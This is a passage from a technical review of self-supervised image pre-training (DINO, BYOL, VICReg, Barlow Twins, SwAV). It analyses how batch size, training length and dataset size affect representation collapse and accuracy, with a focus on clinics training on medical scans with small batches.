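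The low T sharpens the teacher's output. If one output exceeds another by 0.1, it gets 2.7 times the probability in the student but 12 times in the teacher at T = 0.04. Sharpening prevents one kind of collapse, in which every class gets the same probability for every image. Centring prevents the other kind, in which the same class gets the highest probability for every image. If output 7 is high for every image, c₇ will be high too, and after the subtraction class 7 stands out only for images in which it exceeds its own average. When Caron and colleagues removed either centring or sharpening, the model collapsed. Without centring, the entropy of the teacher's probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) fell to 0, which means that one class had all the probability. Without sharpening, it rose to log K, or 11.1, which means that the probabilities were spread perfectly evenly.

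Other images enter DINO's loss only through the centre. Vision transformers do not use batch normalisation, and Caron and colleagues left it out of the final layers too. After each step, the program updates the centre:

c ← m × c + (1 − m) × (mean of the teacher's outputs over the batch).

In their pseudocode this update comes after the loss, so at every step the centre rests entirely on earlier batches.

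With m = 0.9, the latest batch has a weight of 0.1 in the centre, the one before it 0.09, the next 0.081, and so on. The squares of these weights add up to (1 − m)/(1 + m) = 1/19, the same as for a plain average of 19 batches. At a batch size of 8, the centre is therefore about as noisy as an average over 150 images, and its typical error is about 8% of an output's standard deviation across images. At 1,024, the equivalent average is over about 19,500 images and the error is about 0.7%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a plausible value chosen for illustration, the error at batch size 8 is 0.008. Dividing by T = 0.04 gives 0.2, which changes that output's weight in the softmax by about 22%. At 1,024, the change is about 2%.

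A larger m averages over more images but makes the centre slower to follow the network. Caron and colleagues varied m and measured k-NN accuracy on ImageNet:

| m | Batches averaged | Images at B = 8 | Images at B = 1,024 | k-NN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 150 | 19,500 | 69.7% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 1,600 | 204,000 | 69.4% |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 16,000 | 2 million | 0.1% |

Averaging the centre over ten times as many images did not help, so noise in the centre was probably harmless at the batch size used. Of the reported runs, only the one with the slowest centre (m = 0.999) collapsed, presumably because the teacher's outputs had changed by the time the centre caught up. Training did not collapse even at m = 0, where the centre is just the mean of the last batch. If that run used DINO's normal batch of 1,024, its centre was as noisy as it would be with m = 0.9 and a batch of about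 54, so that much noise evidently does not cause collapse.

A clinic using a batch size of 8 could raise m to 0.99 and average over 1,600 images instead of 150. Matching the 19,500 images of the large batch would take an m of about 0.9992, which is higher than the value at which training collapsed. Such a high m may be safer with small batches, because DINO's rule makes the learning rate 128 times lower at 8 than at 1,024, so the network changes less at each step. DINO's sweep varied m but not the batch size, so it does not test this. DINO did learn something at a batch size of 8, though far less than usual.

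### VICReg and Barlow Twins

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, replaced the predictor and teacher with explicit penalties against collapse. Each view yields d = 8,192 outputs, and the loss has three parts:

- 25 times the squared distance between the outputs of the two views, averaged over the batch;
- 25 times a variance term, (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − Sⱼ), where Sⱼ is the standard deviation of output j over the batch;
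- a covariance term, (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ² over all pairs i ≠ j, where C is the covariance matrix of the outputs over the batch.

VICReg computes its variance and covariance terms separately for each set of views. The variance term requires each output to differ between images, and the covariance term discourages outputs from repeating one another. VICReg collapsed without the variance term. Without the covariance term, it reached 57.5% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 68.6% for the full loss.

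A small batch gives a very crude estimate of the covariance matrix C. Subtracting the batch mean from each image's 8,192 outputs makes the B resulting vectors sum to zero, so at most B − 1 of them are independent. C therefore has a rank of at most B − 1, and at a batch size of 8 it describes variation along at most 7 of 8,192 independent directions. Outputs that are uncorrelated over the whole dataset will still look strongly correlated in such a batch.

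The rank determines the size of this effect. If every output has a variance of 1, the covariance term cannot fall below d/(B − 1) − 1. That minimum is 3 at VICReg's normal batch size of 2,048, 31 at 256, and about 1,170 at 8. The weighted variance term never exceeds 25, so at a batch size of 8 the loss is lowest when every output's standard deviation has shrunk to about a sixth of its target. The outputs could still differ between images, but much of the gradient would come from chance correlations.

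Experiments so far suggest that the harm is smaller than the arithmetic implies. VICReg lost only about a point of accuracy at a batch size of 128, where the rank is at most 127. Chance correlations change from batch to batch and partly cancel over a long training run, while real ones persist. It is unclear whether they cancel well enough at a batch size of 8.

Barlow Twins uses correlations between the two views. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, define the loss as

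loss = Σᵢ (1 − Rᵢᵢ)² + 0.005 × Σ Rᵢⱼ² over all pairs i ≠ j,

where Rᵢⱼ is the correlation, over the batch, between output i of the first view and output j of the second. The first sum makes each output agree across views, and the second removes redundancy. With 8,192 outputs there are 67 million pairs. Two unrelated outputs show a chance correlation of about 1/√(B − 1), which is 0.38 at a batch size of 8 and 0.02 at 2,048. Chance alone would then contribute about 48,000 to the loss at a batch size of 8, against 160 at 2,048. For comparison, the first sum is 8,192 when the two views are completely unrelated. In a batch of two, every correlation is exactly 1 or −1, so the second sum can't fall at all.

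Zbontar and colleagues argue that Barlow Twins needs fewer images than InfoNCE. Both losses measure how widely the outputs spread. InfoNCE assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so it needs many samples, while Barlow Twins in effect assumes a Gaussian and has to estimate only correlations. This is a good reason to expect Barlow Twins to hold up better than SimCLR as batches shrink, and it did so down to 256, the smallest batch size they recommend. The argument does not imply that a batch of 8 images is enough.

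In both methods, the batch does more than prevent total collapse. Barlow Twins standardises each output over the batch, which alone rules out a constant output. With only the first sum in the loss it reached 57.3%, against 71.4% for the full loss after 300 epochs. So in both methods, keeping each output varied gave about 57%, and removing redundancy between outputs added another 11 to 14 points. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) similarly reports that batch normalisation still allows dimensional collapse, but whitening, which also removes the correlations between outputs, avoids it. Exact whitening requires a covariance matrix of full rank, so the batch must be larger than the number of outputs. Newer variants such as *Radial-VCReg* (2026) start from the same batch estimates as VICReg.

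### SwAV

SwAV, introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020), groups images into clusters as it trains. It compares each view's output with about 3,000 prototypes, which are trainable cluster centres, and computes a code, a set of weights that assigns the view to the prototypes it most resembles. The network learns to predict the code of one view from the other view of the same image. To prevent collapse, SwAV requires the codes to divide each batch equally among the prototypes, so it cannot assign every image to the same one.

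With a batch of 4,096 images, each prototype receives the equivalent of 1.4 images, and a code can concentrate on one or two prototypes. With a batch of 8, each prototype receives 0.0027 of an image, so every code must spread over at least 375 prototypes and carries very little information about its image. For small batches, SwAV therefore stores about 3,000 outputs from earlier batches and includes them when it computes the codes. These outputs cover about the last 15 batches at a batch size of 256, but at a batch size of 8 they reach back 375 steps, and the network has changed in that time. With a dataset of 138 images, the store would hold each image about 22 times. Using fewer prototypes would be the obvious remedy for a small dataset.

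DINO's centring is a looser form of the same idea, since it uses only the average of each output and does not enforce equal shares. Caron and colleagues compared centring with SwAV's balanced assignment within DINO. With the slowly averaged teacher, accuracy was 76.1% with centring and 76.0% with balanced assignment. When the teacher was a copy of the student, accuracy fell to 0.1% with centring but only to 71.8% with balanced assignment. DINO can take less from the batch because its slowly averaged teacher helps keep training stable.

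### Predictions that differ between methods

The table includes SimCLR for comparison.

| Method | What it takes from other images | Defined at batch size 1? |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Negatives | In name only: the loss is always 0 |
| BYOL and SimSiam with batch normalisation | Means and standard deviations inside the network | No: the projection network gives every image the same output |
| BYOL with group normalisation and weight standardisation | Nothing | Yes |
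| DINO with a vision transformer | The centre, averaged over past batches | Yes, with a centre worth about 19 images at m = 0.9 |
| VICReg | Variance of each output, covariance of each pair | No: the covariance formula divides by zero |
| Barlow Twins | Correlation of each pair of outputs | No: the correlation is 0/0 |
| SwAV | Equal division among prototypes | Only with stored outputs; otherwise every code is the same |

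Almpanakis and Kreshuk's claim that nearly all methods rely on the batch to prevent collapse therefore holds for most methods in this table but not for BYOL. The differences between methods lead to testable predictions.

Gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights once, separates the methods most clearly. For BYOL without batch normalisation, accumulating over 512 batches of 8 would give the same update as one batch of 4,096, provided that the teacher also moves only once. The same is true of DINO if its centre also moves only once. Accumulation doesn't help SimCLR, VICReg or Barlow Twins in this way, because each small batch still has few negatives or gives a poor estimate of the correlations. Grill and colleagues used accumulation when they tested BYOL at different batch sizes, so their results measure the harm from batch normalisation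 but not from the noisier updates that a clinic would face without accumulation.

Replacing batch normalisation should recover much of what BYOL and SimSiam lose at small batch sizes, but little of what SimCLR loses. VICReg and Barlow Twins do better with more outputs when the batch size is large. VICReg, for example, rose from 55.9% with 256 outputs to 68.6% with 8,192. Chance correlations grow with the number of outputs, so this advantage should shrink or reverse at a batch size of 8. For DINO, raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 should help at a batch size of 8, although it did not help in the published sweep.

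If BYOL without batch normalisation also loses accuracy when the batch shrinks, the cause would have to be something that supervised training shares, such as noisier gradients or a badly chosen learning rate. This version of BYOL uses neither negatives nor batch statistics, so they can't explain the loss.

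## Experiments that change the batch size

In a batch-size sweep, researchers pre-train the same network several times with different values of B and score every encoder on the same test. On ImageNet, cutting the batch from its usual size to 128 lowered accuracy by two points for DINO, three for BYOL and four for SimCLR. Runs with much smaller batches are rarer. The best-known result at that scale, that DINO loses 25% at a batch size of 8, probably comes from comparing two runs that also differ in length.

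### The original ImageNet sweeps

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues trained SimCLR with batches of 256 and upwards, and the gaps between batch sizes in short runs mostly closed with longer training. Grill and colleagues then tested their own version of SimCLR alongside BYOL, with batch sizes as small as 64. They trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs, evaluated it with a linear probe and repeated each setting with three random seeds.

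To avoid retuning hyperparameters for each batch size, "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL) averaged the gradients of successive batches until they covered 4,096 images, and only then updated the network and its teacher. Every run therefore made about 94,000 updates. Batch size could affect the result only through the number of negatives in SimCLR and through batch normalisation in both SimCLR and BYOL.

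The table also includes the DINO sweep by Caron and colleagues, who used a small vision transformer, two crops per image and the k-NN test. Scores are comparable within a column but not between DINO and the other two methods.

| Batch size | SimCLR (linear probe, 300 epochs) | BYOL (linear probe, 300 epochs) | DINO (k-NN, 100 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 67.9% | 72.5% | – |
| 2,048 | 67.8% | 72.4% | – |
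| 1,024 | 67.4% | 72.2% | 59.9% |
| 512 | 66.5% | 72.2% | 59.6% |
| 256 | 64.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% |
| 128 | 63.6% | 69.6% | 57.9% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 59.7% | – |

When the batch size fell from 4,096 to 256, BYOL lost only 0.7 points of accuracy and SimCLR lost 3.6, which is the usual evidence that BYOL tolerates small batches. At a batch size of 64, however, BYOL had lost 12.8 points and SimCLR only 8.7. Grill and colleagues believe that batch normalisation caused BYOL's drop. If so, batch normalisation alone lowered BYOL's accuracy by more than batch normalisation and the shortage of negatives together lowered SimCLR's. The sweep can't confirm their explanation, because every run used batch normalisation.

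The SimCLR column also shows that the theory of the stalled gradient predicts accuracy only loosely. In the worked example with a positive similarity of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.1, the factor q is 0.04 at a batch size of 64 and 0.73 at 4,096. The training signal for such a pair is 18 times weaker at the smaller batch size, yet the encoder kept seven-eighths of its accuracy.

Results also varied more between seeds at small batch sizes. SimCLR's best and worst runs differed by almost six points at a batch size of 64 and by about four at 256. The 0.7-point gap between its averages at 256 and 128 is much smaller than this variation, so a sweep with one run per setting could easily misrank the batch sizes.

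DINO's accuracy fell by 0.3, 0.5 and then 1.2 points with each halving of the batch size from 1,024 to 128. Caron and colleagues scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size but left other settings alone, and they expected smaller batches to need retuning. The run at 128 fitted on a single graphics card. Their standard set-up puts 64 images on each of 16 cards and, with two crops per image, uses about 9 gigabytes per card. A clinic with two-dimensional images such as X-rays, at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, can therefore use a batch of 64 on one modest card. Batches of 8 or fewer are mainly a problem for three-dimensional scans, larger networks and images that need high resolution.

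### Where the 25% figure comes from

Singh and Cirrone, introducing their method CASS, repeat the common claim that DINO loses 25% when the batch size drops to 8. Judging by the numbers, the figure most likely comes from the DINO paper. Caron and colleagues report one run at a batch size of 8, which reached 35.2% after 50 epochs. Their run at 1,024 reached 59.9% after 100 epochs, a difference of 24.7 points.

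That difference is 25 percentage points, a 41% loss relative to 59.9%. More importantly, the run with the smaller batch was only half as long. Other results in the same paper give a rough idea of how much the shorter training lowered accuracy. Without extra crops, DINO's k-NN accuracy at the standard batch size was 59.9% after 100 epochs and 67.9% after 300, a gain of 8 points. If every doubling of training length adds the same amount, that amount is about 5 points. Gains usually shrink as training gets longer, so going from 50 to 100 epochs probably adds more than that. At most about 20 of the 25 points would then be due to the small batch and the settings that went with it.

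Even the baseline is uncertain, because Caron and colleagues do not say how they scored the run at batch size 8 or how many crops it used. They report it directly after the k-NN sweep with two crops, so 59.9% is the natural comparison. With a linear probe, the 100-epoch run with two crops reached 67.8%, which would make the gap 33 points. With k-NN and extra crops, the comparable figure is 70.9%, which would make the gap 36 points.

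Caron and colleagues presented the run as a sign that very large models, which barely fit one image on a GPU, could still be trained. They did not claim it was the best result DINO could reach at that batch size, and it is unlikely to be, given the settings they probably used.

### Settings that have to change with the batch

If the run at batch size 8 followed DINO's proportional rule, its peak learning rate was about 0.000016, 128 times lower than at batch size 1,024. The run also took 128 times as many steps per epoch. The lower learning rate and the extra steps cancel if each step moves a weight by the learning rate times the gradient.

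But DINO uses an optimiser called AdamW, which divides the gradient of each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Let μ be the gradient of one weight averaged over the whole dataset, σ the spread of that gradient between images and η the learning rate. The average movement per step is then roughly

η × μ / √(μ² + σ²/B).

With a small batch, the noise term σ²/B is much larger than μ², so the movement per step is about ημ√B/σ. An epoch has N/B steps, which makes the movement per epoch

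ηNμ / (σ√B).

To keep the movement per epoch constant, the learning rate has to change with the square root of the batch size. Under DINO's proportional rule, the movement shrinks with √B. Between batch sizes of 1,024 and 8, it could shrink by a factor of up to 11, though the factor would be smaller if noise does not dominate at 1,024. The square-root rule would have set the peak rate at 0.00018 instead of 0.000016. This estimate suggests that the network in the 35.2% run moved much too slowly. It is consistent with the results of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, whose small-batch SimCLR runs improved under a square-root rule, although they used a different optimiser.

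A learning rate that is too low can reduce accuracy this much even when the batch size stays the same. Grill and colleagues varied BYOL's base learning rate at a fixed batch size of 4,096, and accuracy was 72.5% at 0.3, 65.0% at 0.1 and 34.8% at 0.01. BYOL's optimiser also differs from DINO's, so these drops don't apply directly to DINO, but they show how easily one can mistake the effect of a bad learning rate for an effect of batch size in a sweep.

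The teacher network raises a similar problem. It averages the student's weights over roughly 250 steps, which cover 256,000 images at a batch size of 1,024 but only 2,000 at a batch size of 8, so at 8 the teacher is nearly a copy of the student. Caron and colleagues found that DINO learned nothing when the teacher was the student from one step earlier. It reached 66.6% k-NN accuracy when the teacher was the student from the previous epoch, and 72.8% with the slowly averaged teacher. Covering 256,000 images at a batch size of 8 would require an averaging constant of about 0.99997.

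Grill and colleagues made this kind of adjustment when they trained BYOL for 1,000 epochs at a batch size of 512. They raised the teacher's constant from 0.996 to 0.9995 so that it averaged over the same number of images as at 4,096. They also lowered the learning rate from 3.2 to 0.8, which is between the values from the proportional rule (0.4) and the square-root rule (1.1). BYOL reached 73.7%, compared with 74.3% at 4,096. They believed that a batch size of 256 could also match 4,096 with proper tuning.

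Researchers also have to decide how many updates to run at each batch size. The table shows three ways to compare a batch of 64 with one of 4,096 on ImageNet when the large-batch model trains for 300 epochs.

| What stays fixed | Updates at B = 4,096 | Updates at B = 64 | Epochs at B = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs, averaging gradients over 4,096 images | 94,000 | 94,000 | 300 |
| Epochs, updating after every batch | 94,000 | 6 million | 300 |
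| Number of updates | 94,000 | 94,000 | 4.7 |

Averaging gradients over several small batches before each update isolates how a method depends on the other images in the batch. It needs no extra memory, so a clinic can do it too. Updating after every batch adds the effects of noisier gradients and of the chosen learning rate and teacher constant. If the number of updates stays fixed, the small-batch run trains on 64 times fewer images, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of shorter training.

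Other results below a batch size of 64 come from papers that propose methods for training with small batches. These include Almpanakis and Kreshuk's sweep from 1 to 64 for IConE and the baselines for TriBYOL, a variant of BYOL. The researchers had more reason to tune their own methods than the baselines.

### Newer results on DINO and BYOL

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization*, argue that DINO is hard to train because its protection against collapse depends on a delicate balance of settings. They changed one setting at a time from the official configuration, which reaches 76.1% k-NN accuracy. Training broke down early in all three cases:

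- when they lowered the teacher's averaging constant from 0.996 to 0.9;
- when they removed the normalisation of the weights in the last layer;
- when they started the teacher's temperature at its final value of 0.07 instead of raising it gradually from 0.04.

Caron and colleagues had already reported the temperature failure and solved it by raising the temperature gradually. The change to the teacher is more relevant to small batches. It cuts the teacher's average from about 250 steps to 10, and BYOL still reaches 68.4% accuracy after the same change. A clinic that reduces the batch size without adjusting the teacher also averages the teacher over fewer images. DINO did learn at a batch size of 8, so a short average does not always break training, but DINO evidently tolerates one less well than BYOL.

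DINO also failed when Wu and colleagues moved from a base-sized vision transformer to a large one with the same settings. When they pre-trained on COCO, a photograph dataset about a tenth the size of ImageNet, DINO trained but did much worse than their own method. Researchers who apply DINO's default settings to medical scans change the data, the batch size and often the network at once, so it may be hard to tell which change caused a poor result.

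Wu and colleagues' method, SimDINO, drops the centring, the softmax and the 65,536 outputs. It compares the two networks' 256-number outputs directly and adds a term that rewards the batch for spreading out:

R = ½ log det( I + (d/ε²) Γ ),

where d = 256, Γ is the covariance matrix of the outputs over the batch (computed without subtracting the mean), I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. An equivalent form of the determinant contains only the similarities between pairs of images in the batch. The term is largest when the images' outputs are all at right angles to one another, so the other images act as negatives. SimDINO is therefore more stable than DINO but takes more from the current batch.

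SimDINO's batch sweep shows no sign that it tolerates small batches better than DINO. With a small vision transformer trained for 100 epochs, k-NN accuracy was 69.6% at a batch size of 1,024, 69.7% at 512 and 68.3% at 256. Accuracy fell 1.3 points from 1,024 to 256, compared with 0.8 in the original DINO sweep. SimDINO used twelve crops per image and the DINO sweep two, so the half-point difference between these drops means little. Wu and colleagues did not run DINO at the same batch sizes, and they stopped at 256, well above the sizes where the other sweeps show large drops in accuracy.

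Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* that BYOL's accuracy on ImageNet fell quickly as the batch shrank, contrary to its reputation for stability. They treat each batch as a small classification task in which every image is its own class, and argue that the encoder solves this task partly through incidental features such as background or style. To prevent this, they fill each batch with images that match in those features. With these batches, BYOL stayed stable over a wide range of batch sizes.

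Their argument fits contrastive methods better than BYOL, whose loss never compares different images. The fall may have a simpler explanation. Qiang and colleagues kept the original settings of every method they tested. If they also updated BYOL after every batch, the small-batch runs had a teacher constant meant for batches of 4,096, and perhaps an unsuitable learning rate. BYOL would then lose accuracy much faster than it did for Grill and colleagues, who averaged the gradients over several batches before each update. The two results would not conflict, because only Grill and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of batch normalisation.

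### Sweeps on medical images

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Cardiac MR Sequence Classification*, varied the batch size from 4 to about 1,024 on heart scans. Their model classified images by MRI sequence, the scanner setting used to produce them. This is useful for sorting archives, but a sequence type is much easier to define than a diagnosis. They started from a vision transformer with ImageNet weights, pre-trained it for 200 epochs on 28,890 images of 84 × 84 pixels, and then fine-tuned it with labels.

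A batch size of 256 worked best. Smaller batches did slightly worse and larger ones also did worse, though the AUC stayed above 0.70 throughout. Wang and colleagues conclude that moderate batches are best and that very large ones can hurt performance. But the large-batch runs also took fewer training steps. With 28,890 images, 200 epochs take about 5,600 steps at a batch size of 1,024, 22,600 at 256 and 1.4 million at 4. The decline above 256 may be due to too few steps, and Wang and colleagues do not report how they adjusted the learning rate.

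An AUC above 0.70 also does not by itself show that pre-training helped, because supervised training without self-supervised pre-training reached 0.758 after 10 epochs and 0.743 after 50. Pre-training raised these figures to 0.765 and 0.784, gains of 0.007 and 0.041. A small-batch run that fell close to 0.70 would have been worse than no pre-training.

It is unclear which kind of method the sweep tested. Wang and colleagues say they used SimSiam, which has no negatives. However, the loss they print is NT-Xent, SimCLR's loss, which uses other images in the batch as negatives, and they describe the sweep as varying the number of negatives. If they used SimSiam, the result supports the view that methods without negatives cope with small batches. If they used the printed loss, the theory also predicts a mild effect, but because the formula has no temperature, which is the same as setting τ to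 1. In the worked example, q at a batch size of 4 is then 0.73, instead of 0.002 at the usual temperature of 0.1, so the printed loss would hardly stall in a small batch.

A linear probe on the original ImageNet features scored AUCs of only 0.356 and 0.394 with two vision transformers. This also suggests a fault in the evaluation, because a trained classifier should not score so far below chance. The sweep is therefore weak evidence that 256 is the best batch size. Its more useful finding is that training did not fail even with batches as small as 4.

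*Resource and data efficient self supervised learning* (2021) started from ImageNet weights, continued with contrastive pre-training on the target images, and compared batches of 32 and 1,024. It reported that smaller batches made a negligible difference. Because the encoder already had useful features before the first step, even a poor second round of pre-training may have left most of them intact. These results are encouraging for a clinic that starts from ImageNet weights, but they don't show that a small batch is enough to train an encoder from scratch.

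With three-dimensional scans, a fixed amount of memory can hold many small crops or a few large ones. In nnFoundation (2026), 256 crops of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels gave better results than 4 crops of 128 × 128 × 128. Both batches contain about 8.4 million voxels, so they should need similar amounts of memory in a convolutional network. This suggests that a clinic with one graphics card may do better with many small crops than with a batch of four large ones. But each small crop has only a 64th of the volume of a large one. At a resolution of one millimetre, it is about three centimetres across and may miss the context that a diagnosis needs. The comparison also changes the crop size and the batch size together, so it can't show which of them helped. A run with 4 crops of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels would separate the two effects.

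## How the amount and kind of unlabelled data matter

A dataset with few images limits self-supervised pre-training even when the graphics card can hold a large batch. Most experiments that shrink the dataset also shorten the training, which can exaggerate the effect. When researchers cut ImageNet to 1% of its images but kept the number of updates constant, DINO lost about eight points of accuracy, and two masked-reconstruction methods lost about one point.

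### Why few images hurt

With a smaller dataset, the encoder gets fewer updates unless it trains for more epochs, which means seeing the same images more often. After thousands of repetitions, it can match two views of a scan by features specific to that scan, such as a pacemaker or a marker in the corner. The loss keeps falling, but these features don't help with new patients.

With a small dataset, the encoder is also less likely to group similar patients. The loss only pulls together views of the same image, so it doesn't indicate which patients share a disease. If a crop from patient A's lung looks almost the same as a crop from patient B's, the encoder has to give the two crops similar representations. Since it also ties each crop to the rest of its own X-ray, A and B end up close together. In a large dataset, chains of similar crops can connect even patients whose own scans share little,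 but in a dataset of 138 images many links are missing, so the position of A relative to B is largely a matter of chance. Altering the images more strongly creates more overlap between patients but may remove signs of disease. None of the experiments below measures this overlap, so it is unclear how much of the damage from small datasets is due to a lack of it.

The type of network matters too. A convolutional network is built to treat neighbouring pixels as related, while a vision transformer has to learn this from data. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, trained both kinds from random weights on about 75,000 labelled chest X-rays. The convolutional network, ResNet-50, reached an AUC of 0.751, and the transformer, ViT-S, reached 0.648.

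Transformers can do better than convolutional networks on small datasets. *DINO-A* (Radzikowski, Modrzejewski and Rokita, 2026) used DINO to train a transformer and a convolutional network on about 41,000 sound clips, converted into images of frequency over time. The convolutional network was better at recognising spoken words, but the transformer was better on environmental sounds and music, and averaged 70.1% over four tasks, against 65.0%.

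The same experiments suggest a weakness specific to DINO, whose final layer sorts images into 65,536 invented classes. ImageNet supplies about 20 images per class, but the sound clips supplied only 0.6. Radzikowski and colleagues suspect that most classes then receive too few examples to be meaningful. An audio version of BYOL, whose loss directly compares much shorter lists of numbers, averaged 82.0% after pre-training on the same clips. The explanation is still a hypothesis because they have not yet reported results on a larger collection and did not vary the number of classes. Another possible cause is that their DINO runs used six extra small crops per clip, any of which may contain only silence. A clinic could easily test the hypothesis by reducing the number of classes.

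### Shrinking the big photograph collections

El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021), in *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, separated the effect of dataset size from that of training length. They trained for 300 epochs on all of ImageNet, 3,000 on a tenth of it and 30,000 on a hundredth, so every run made the same number of updates. They then tested each encoder on iNaturalist-2019, a collection of plant and animal photographs. BEiT and SplitMask are masked reconstruction methods that predict a code for each hidden patch.

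| Pre-training images | Epochs | DINO | BEiT | SplitMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet (1.28 million) | 300 | 78.4% | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| 10% of ImageNet | 3,000 | 73.1% | 74.5% | 75.4% |
| 1% of ImageNet (about 12,800) | 30,000 | 70.1% | 74.1% | 74.8% |
| COCO (about 118,000) | 3,000 | 71.9% | 74.4% | 76.3% |

DINO was the best of the three methods with all the images and the worst with a tenth of them. Its 8.3-point loss comes from having fewer different images, and includes the effect of any memorisation over 30,000 epochs. El-Nouby and colleagues saw slight overfitting when they trained SplitMask on very long schedules, but SplitMask pre-trained on only 1,000 images, one per class, still gained four points over training from scratch. It also uses a contrastive loss, so a method that compares images does not necessarily need a large dataset.

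The advantage of masked reconstruction may not hold under other tests. The scores above come from fine-tuning, and Olerinskiy (2026) notes in *How Does the Downstream Accuracy of Barlow Twins Scale* that the ranking reverses under a linear probe.

COCO is about as large as the 10% ImageNet subset, but its photographs show cluttered scenes rather than one central object. DINO did 1.2 points worse after pre-training on COCO than on the ImageNet subset, while SplitMask did better. DINO trains a model to match different crops of the same image. Two crops of a photograph of a dog usually both show the dog, but in a street scene one may show a bus and the other a tree. A chest X-ray is more like the street scene, since one crop may contain the heart and the other only the top of a lung.

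Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, trained SimCLR on subsets of three photograph collections. Cutting the training set from a million images to 500,000 typically lowered accuracy by less than one or two points, and cutting it to 250,000 lowered accuracy by two to four. Between 250,000 and 50,000 images, accuracy often fell by more than ten points. But they report that halving the dataset halves the training time, which implies that they kept the number of epochs fixed. The runs on 50,000 images therefore made a fifth as many updates as those on 250,000, so the ten-point drop probably overstates the effect of having fewer images.

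Their other main finding was that pre-training on the target collection always beat pre-training on a different one when each had a million images. On plant and animal species, SimCLR reached 49.3% accuracy after pre-training on species photographs and 37.3% after pre-training on ImageNet. On satellite images, it did best after pre-training on satellite images, although ImageNet is far more varied. Mixing several collections did not help much.

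Konstantakos, Cani and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised visual learning in the low-data regime*, looked for the dataset size below which pre-training is not worth doing. They pre-trained a network with SimCLR on up to 100,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes and compared it with the same network trained from scratch on the labels. With all the images, the correct class was among the pre-trained network's top five guesses 73.5% of the time, against 70.6% for the network trained from scratch. With half the images, the pre-trained network did worse, at 63.9% against 64.8%. They put the threshold between 50,000 and 65,000 images.

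That limit of 50,000 images is specific to the test, because the pre-trained encoder stayed frozen while the network trained from scratch could adjust every weight using tens of thousands of labels, which a clinic rarely has. The paper's own medical experiment also suggests that the method can work with fewer images. DINO pre-trained on 32,000 medical images classified chest X-rays with 76.4% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for a transformer with supervised ImageNet weights, although the difference is only about 14 of the 756 test images.

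### Two student theses on 1,000 to 100,000 images

In two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, both submitted in June 2026 under the same supervisors, students pre-trained a small vision transformer with about five million weights on as few as 1,000 images. The images were 64 × 64 pixels and came from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. Both students repeated their main runs with three random seeds.

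Margulis (2026), in *Reducing Data for Vision Foundation Models*, trained DINO for 200 epochs at a batch size of 256. A linear probe on CIFAR-10 scored 79.1% after pre-training on 100,000 images and 41.1% after pre-training on 1,000, the same as with an untrained encoder. Margulis concludes that pre-training on 1,000 images brings no measurable benefit, treating dataset size as the only variable. But the number of updates also fell, from about 78,000 to about 800. DINO's teacher initially averages the student's weights over roughly 250 steps, so the smallest run may have ended before DINO had learned much.

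Margulis also trained on 32,000 images for 600 epochs. This allows a fairer comparison with the run of 200 epochs on 100,000 images, because the two take almost the same number of updates.

| Images | Epochs | Updates | Linear probe (CIFAR-10) | k-NN (Tiny-ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 200 | 25,000 | 62.5% | 21.8% |
| 32,000 | 600 | 75,000 | 73.2% | 32.9% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 78,000 | 79.1% | 39.5% |

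The smaller dataset trails by 16.7 points on the linear probe with equal epochs, but by only 5.9 points with nearly equal updates. Shorter training therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the original gap, and the fraction is almost the same for the k-NN scores. The long run has only two seeds, but the change in the gap is many times larger than the difference between seeds.

DINO's usual six small extra crops also slowed learning in short runs. On 32,000 images, leaving them out raised the score after 200 epochs from 62.5% to 70.1%. After 600 epochs, the gain had shrunk to one percentage point.

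Olerinskiy trained Barlow Twins on the same photographs for 1,000 epochs and kept the best saved version of each network. Averaged over 19 small classification tasks, a linear probe scored 24.4% on an untrained encoder, 33.7% after pre-training on 1,000 images and 39.2% after 100,000. The first 1,000 images added 9.3 points, and the next 99,000 added 5.5. The smallest Barlow Twins run could make up to 4,000 updates, about five times as many as DINO's, so these results don't show that Barlow Twins is better than DINO on small datasets.

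The 1,000-image run also gives the clearest evidence of memorisation. Its k-NN accuracy on new photographs peaked near epoch 580, then fell by about 15% of its value by epoch 1,000. The effective rank of the representations, which measures how many independent directions they use, kept rising to about 106 out of 192, whereas dimensional collapse would have lowered it. Olerinskiy reads the decline in accuracy as overfitting but notes that the constant learning rate could also have caused it. Stopping near the peak avoided the loss, but finding the peak took 10,000 labelled photographs, ten times the size of the pre-training set. A clinic would have a much smaller labelled sample.

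Neither thesis offers much evidence about medical images. In Olerinskiy's runs, increasing the unlabelled data from 1,000 to 100,000 photographs raised scores by only 3.3 points on the task group that includes medical and satellite images, compared with 10.4 points on everyday photographs. Margulis's encoders scored 73.59% at detecting diabetic eye disease at every dataset size, and also without any training, because the classifier always predicted the most common class.

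### Chest X-rays, and images of the wrong kind

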